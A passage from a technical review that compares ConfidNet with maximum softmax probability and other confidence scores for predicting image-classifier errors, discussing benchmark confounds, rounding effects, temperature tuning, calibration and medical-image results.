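For each score, Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide whether to train the classifier with dropout. On CIFAR-100 and the wildlife photos, they trained without dropout for MSP and with dropout for ConfidNet. On CIFAR-100, dropout made ConfidNet's classifier less accurate, which raises its AURC regardless of how well ConfidNet ranks the predictions.

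The paper also contains a fairer comparison, in a separate test of rounding errors that applies MSP to a CIFAR-100 classifier with the same accuracy as ConfidNet's. The two classifiers are almost certainly the same. The last two columns here use the earlier formula for the AURC of a perfect ranking at a given error rate.

| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AURC of a perfect ranking | Excess AURC |
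|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained without dropout | 75.1% | 87.4% | 70.2 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| MSP, trained with dropout | 73.3% | 87.3% | 77.4 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| ConfidNet, trained with dropout | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 | 39.3 | 33.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

On the same classifier, ConfidNet lowers AURC by 6%, from 77.4 to 72.7. Corbière and colleagues reported a 4% reduction on CIFAR-100. The two groups also roughly agree on CIFAR-10 (5% in FD-Shifts, 7% in the original) and SVHN (about 1% in both). FD-Shifts therefore reproduces the original results fairly well, although this is easy to miss in the main comparison.

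If the classifier can be chosen freely, MSP without dropout, which scores 70.2, is still the better option. Jaeger and colleagues presumably chose dropout for ConfidNet because ConfidNet did better with it on the validation data. A classifier trained without dropout may fit its training images more closely, leaving fewer errors for ConfidNet to learn from.

On the four datasets where both scores had the same dropout setting, ConfidNet has the lower AURC in 8 of 14 conditions and ties in one. In the other five, its AURC is higher by at most 1 on the scale used here. Its gains on tumour slides and corrupted CIFAR-10 images are much larger.

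On the wildlife photographs, by contrast, the choice of classifier explains very little of the gap between MSP and ConfidNet. With a dropout-trained classifier that matches ConfidNet's in accuracy, MSP has an AURC of 69.0, against 143 for ConfidNet. ConfidNet's head trained for about 40,000 steps on these photographs, though in only 5 passes, compared with roughly 28,000 steps on the tumour slides, where it did very well. Jaeger and colleagues attribute such results to a failure to generalise to more complex datasets. They write that faulty reimplementation caused none of the effects they observed, but their checks on ConfidNet used only the small-image datasets from the original paper, so a problem specific to the wildlife training run can't be ruled out.

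### Why AUROC and AURC disagree about dropout

ConfidNet has the best AUROC of the twelve scores in 7 of the 23 conditions, but the best AURC in only one, the slides from unseen hospitals. Much of the difference comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which here averages the probabilities from 50 runs of the classifier.

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet has the better AUROC, at 88.9% against 87.5%, but Monte Carlo dropout has the better (lower) AURC, at 67.0 against 72.7. As in the original CIFAR-100 results, averaging makes the classifier more accurate, which improves AURC but does not count toward AUROC. The higher accuracy lowers Monte Carlo dropout's AURC by 6.5 points and its slightly worse ranking raises it by 0.8, for a net lead of 5.7.

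The same pattern holds on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. ConfidNet has a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout (87.8% against 86.6%), but dropout's averaging raises accuracy from 72.8% to 75.0% and lowers AURC to 81.4, compared with 88.8 for ConfidNet.

Jaeger and colleagues count Monte Carlo dropout among the softmax baselines that no method beats overall. That is reasonable for their purpose, but Monte Carlo dropout needs 50 runs per image, so doing worse than it isn't the same as doing worse than plain MSP, which needs only one.

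### The gain on tumour slides

ConfidNet's best result is on the tumour slides, where it halves the AURC of MSP without changing the classifier's accuracy of 94.0%. A perfect ranking at that accuracy would still have an AURC of about 1.8.

The task has two classes, so MSP and the predicted class determine the whole softmax output. Entropy must therefore have the same AURC as MSP, and both score 10.1. ConfidNet's gain must come from using the predicted class or the image features. If the classifier's "tumour" predictions were wrong much more often than its "no tumour" predictions at the same MSP, a separate correction for each class might capture part of the gain, but Jaeger and colleagues don't test this.

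On slides from unseen hospitals, accuracy falls to 73.9% and ConfidNet's lead in AUROC shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.4. If patches from the same slide were in both the training data and the ordinary test data, ConfidNet could have learned which slides the classifier gets wrong, which would not help at a new hospital. ConfidNet still beats MSP after the change of source, whereas the confidence network for ragas fell well below MSP.

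A better classifier helped far more. Jaeger and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, for each dataset. With plain MSP, its AURC was 14.2 on CIFAR-100, 0.09 on the ordinary tumour slides and 62.5 on slides from unseen hospitals. Among the tests on ordinary images, the transformer did worse than the convolutional classifier only on the wildlife photos. The main results don't include ConfidNet for the transformers, so it is unknown whether ConfidNet could have improved these figures.

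### New classes and fixed thresholds

TCP has no natural definition for an image from a new class, because the classifier gives no probability to that class. ConfidNet never trains on such images, and could give them low scores only if they happened to resemble images the classifier gets wrong.

ConfidNet mostly did about as well as MSP. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, their AURCs (lower is better) ranged from about 200 to 430 and differed by at most 2 on each set of new images. ConfidNet had one large lead, 285 against 321, when a CIFAR-100 classifier received images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. But the learned score contributed little there, since entropy reached 289 on a classifier with the same accuracy as ConfidNet's, and the largest logit reached 270.

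A distribution shift can also make the threshold unreliable, even if the score still ranks predictions well. Jaeger and colleagues illustrated this with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. An algorithm used the validation images to choose a threshold that accepted as many predictions as possible while keeping the error rate among them below 15% with high probability. The error rate stayed within this limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it on corrupted ones, first for thresholds chosen with less statistical caution. A user who expects shifted inputs would need labelled examples of them to set a reliable threshold.

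### Rounding errors in MSP

MSP can itself be improved, sometimes by more than ConfidNet has ever gained over it. One improvement is purely numerical.

Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers. If the top logit exceeds every other by more than about 17, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rounds to exactly 1. Predictions with leads of 18 and 30 then have the same MSP, so they can't be ranked by it. With 16-bit numbers this happens at a lead of about 8, and with 64-bit numbers at about 37.

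Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on their classifiers:

| Classifier and dataset | Predictions affected at 32 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 53% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Vision transformer, SVHN | 47% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 17% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

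Converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax raises the AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 by nine points with the transformer but barely raises it with the convolutional network. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain ConfidNet's original gains, which came from small convolutional networks. But comparing a confidence network with 32-bit MSP on a very confident modern classifier could make the network look better than it is, because rounding lowers the MSP score. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit MSP throughout their benchmark.

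### Tuning the temperature and the logits

Temperature scaling offers another way to strengthen MSP, since it can change the ranking when there are three or more classes.

The reason is visible if one writes MSP at temperature T in terms of the gaps between the top logit and all the logits:

MSP = 1 / Σ_k exp(−(z_max − z_k)/T)

At a very low temperature, only the second most likely class affects the sum much, so the ranking depends on the gap between the top two logits. At a very high temperature, every class counts about equally, and the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit. The temperature therefore controls how much the less likely classes affect the score, and the best setting can differ between classifiers.

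Researchers usually choose T to make the probabilities better calibrated. Galil and colleagues found that this improved the ranking for some ImageNet classifiers and worsened it for others. Cattelan and Silva instead choose the T that gives the lowest AURC on held-out data.

They also propose a different score. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their overall size, and takes the largest:

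score = max_k (z_k − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖_p

Here z̄ is the average logit and ‖v‖_p is (Σ|v_k|^p)^(1/p), with p tuned on held-out data. With p at 2, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) both get a score of 0.71. MSP gives them 0.67 and 0.87, because doubling the logits raises the top softmax probability. If a classifier produces large logits for reasons unrelated to being right, dividing by the norm removes the effect of their size on the score. The division acts like a temperature that varies by input.

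Tuning of this kind, with at most one labelled held-out image per class, lowered a normalised version of AURC by up to 62% on 84 ImageNet classifiers. The most striking case is EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose MSP did worst in the ImageNet comparison by Galil and colleagues. No threshold on its MSP brings the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, but after tuning the classifier can reach a 2% error rate while accepting 55% of the images. Cattelan and Silva report that after tuning, a classifier's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The gains persisted under distribution shift.

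Cattelan and Silva considered only scores computed from the logits, so they didn't test ConfidNet. A confidence network might still improve on a tuned score, since it can use the image features. But when the network is compared with untuned MSP, its measured gain includes improvements that tuning a single parameter could also achieve. Cattelan and Silva also cite 2023 work by Feng and colleagues on methods that train a classifier together with a confidence output. Some of the best of these methods gave better results when the confidence output was discarded after training and MSP was used instead.

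### Calibration can make the ranking worse

One might hope to fix MSP by training a better calibrated classifier, but this often backfires. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several training methods that are known to reduce overconfidence. The results here are for ResNet110, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with MSP as the score:

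| Training method | AUROC | AURC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 9.9 | 45.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 10.7 | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 15.1 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 24.5 | 44.8% |

Label smoothing, which moves a little of each target's probability to the wrong classes, lowers AUROC by nine points and more than doubles AURC, with hardly any change in accuracy. But at the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions, it misses about as many errors as standard training does. The damage must therefore be mostly among the more confident predictions.

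Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence just by bringing average confidence in line with accuracy. This can lower the scores of correct predictions as well as errors and bring the two groups closer together. They found that temperature scaling didn't improve failure prediction either. This is consistent with the ImageNet results because the temperature there was tuned for AURC. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extends the finding to many methods designed for out-of-distribution detection.

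Their own remedy is to train the classifier towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights don't alter the predictions much. They report that this lowers the classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions while keeping its confidence in correct ones high. Anyone able to retrain the classifier could use this method instead of a confidence network.

Zhu and colleagues did not include ConfidNet in these comparisons, but they warn that it may fail when the classifier makes few or no errors on its training images. They also write that, as far as they know, only two other methods can outperform the MSP baseline. The FD-Shifts results on matched classifiers suggest that ConfidNet can too, although its gains there are mostly small.

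### Medical images

Failure prediction is useful in medicine because a doctor can look at the cases that a system rejects. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores, including ConfidNet, on six datasets. Three contain tiny images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs, and the other three contain chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. Bernhardt's group trained most models five times. Unlike Jaeger's group, they chose AUROC as a main metric so that the classifier's accuracy would not affect the comparison.

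In Bernhardt and colleagues' benchmark, no score consistently beat the softmax baseline. They show the ConfidNet results only as plots, but state that ConfidNet was among the computationally demanding methods that brought no consistent improvement. The agreement with FD-Shifts is useful because the two groups used different metrics and mostly different kinds of images.

The test is somewhat unfavourable to ConfidNet, though. Bernhardt and colleagues trained only the head, without fine-tuning the encoder, which had provided most of the gain on the CIFAR datasets. The ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, about 550 of them for training. Its test set has about 156 images and 40 errors, too few to detect a modest difference between scores.

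In the two-class X-ray and retina tasks, Bernhardt and colleagues set the decision threshold to give a 20% false-positive rate on validation data, so the classifier doesn't always predict the more probable class. This undermines TCP as a target. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the classifier gives two patients, one ill and one healthy, a 0.3 probability of disease each. It reports disease for both. TCP is 0.3 for the ill patient, whose prediction is correct, and 0.7 for the healthy patient, whose prediction is wrong. Even oracle TCP therefore gives the error a higher confidence score than the correct prediction.

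The two bounds on TCP, and the guarantee that it never ranks worse than MSP, hold only if the classifier picks its most probable class. With any other decision rule, whether the classifier is correct would be a safer target than TCP. The decision thresholds aren't reported, so it is hard to tell how many X-rays and retina photographs this affected.

Bernhardt and colleagues also argue that temperature scaling can't affect failure detection. This is true only of their two-class tasks. On the other four, a tuned temperature might have made the baseline even harder to beat.

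### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly confirmed that MSP is hard to beat on ordinary errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* applies the FD-Shifts protocol to 22 scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. It trains convolutional classifiers in three ways, one of which is ordinary cross-entropy with a ConfidNet head.

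The study uses statistical tests on the scores' ranks to find the group of scores that can't be distinguished statistically from the best one. For ordinary errors of the convolutional classifiers, the leading groups consist mainly of MSP, learned confidence outputs and GEN, a generalised form of entropy. MSP and GEN also lead for vision transformers. A learned score in the leading group is competitive, but its place there doesn't show that it improves on MSP.

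Different methods do best when the test images come from new classes. On convolutional networks, scores based on the logits are best when the new images resemble the training data, and scores based on distances between features become more competitive as the images become less similar. Learned confidence outputs are not among the best methods in those tests. This fits the FD-Shifts results, where ConfidNet's clearest gains were on images from the classifier's own classes.

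Training the classifier differently can also make MSP a better score. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that recognise actions in video from two inputs, the frames and the motion between them. Plain MSP roughly matched or beat entropy, the largest logit and a related energy score on most of the paper's four datasets. DOCTOR's AUROC was within 0.2 points of MSP's on all four.

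Liu and colleagues noticed that when the network is wrong, its confidence from both inputs together is often lower than its confidence from one input alone. The two inputs probably disagree in such cases. Their method penalises this lower confidence during training and also swaps parts of the two inputs' features to create artificial failures. Corbière and colleagues had suggested creating artificial errors for ConfidNet, but Liu and colleagues use them to train the classifier itself, and their final score is still MSP.

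| Dataset | AUROC, standard training | AUROC, new training |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 88.3% | 92.0% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.5% | 79.3% |
| HAC | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Kinetics-600 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Accuracy also rose slightly on all four datasets. The HAC result calls for caution because the published rates imply only 39 errors under standard training and 33 under the new method. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with ConfidNet. A confidence network that received the separate confidence of each input could use the same information without changing the classifier, but nobody appears to have tested this against their method.

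Extra information doesn't always help. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a small experiment on CIFAR-10 with a single trained ResNet-18, in which MSP had an AUROC of 92.3% and the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class had 82.2%. A logistic regression that combined this distance with MSP and entropy reached 88.1%, worse than MSP alone.

The regression was fitted to the correctness target on 1,000 held-out images, 76 of which the classifier got wrong. Having so few errors may be part of the problem, but the same regression without the distance reached 92.4%. A more likely reason is that most predictions have an MSP near 1 and an entropy near 0, so even a modest weight on the distance can reorder them. A more flexible model could learn to use the distance only where it helps, but it would need more errors.

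Because of the poorer ranking, fewer predictions could be accepted at a guaranteed error rate. Gogulapati used 1,000 further labelled images to choose thresholds that guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions, with 95% confidence across all the rules considered. Under that guarantee, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the threshold on entropy combined with the distance accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the combined score met the guarantee.
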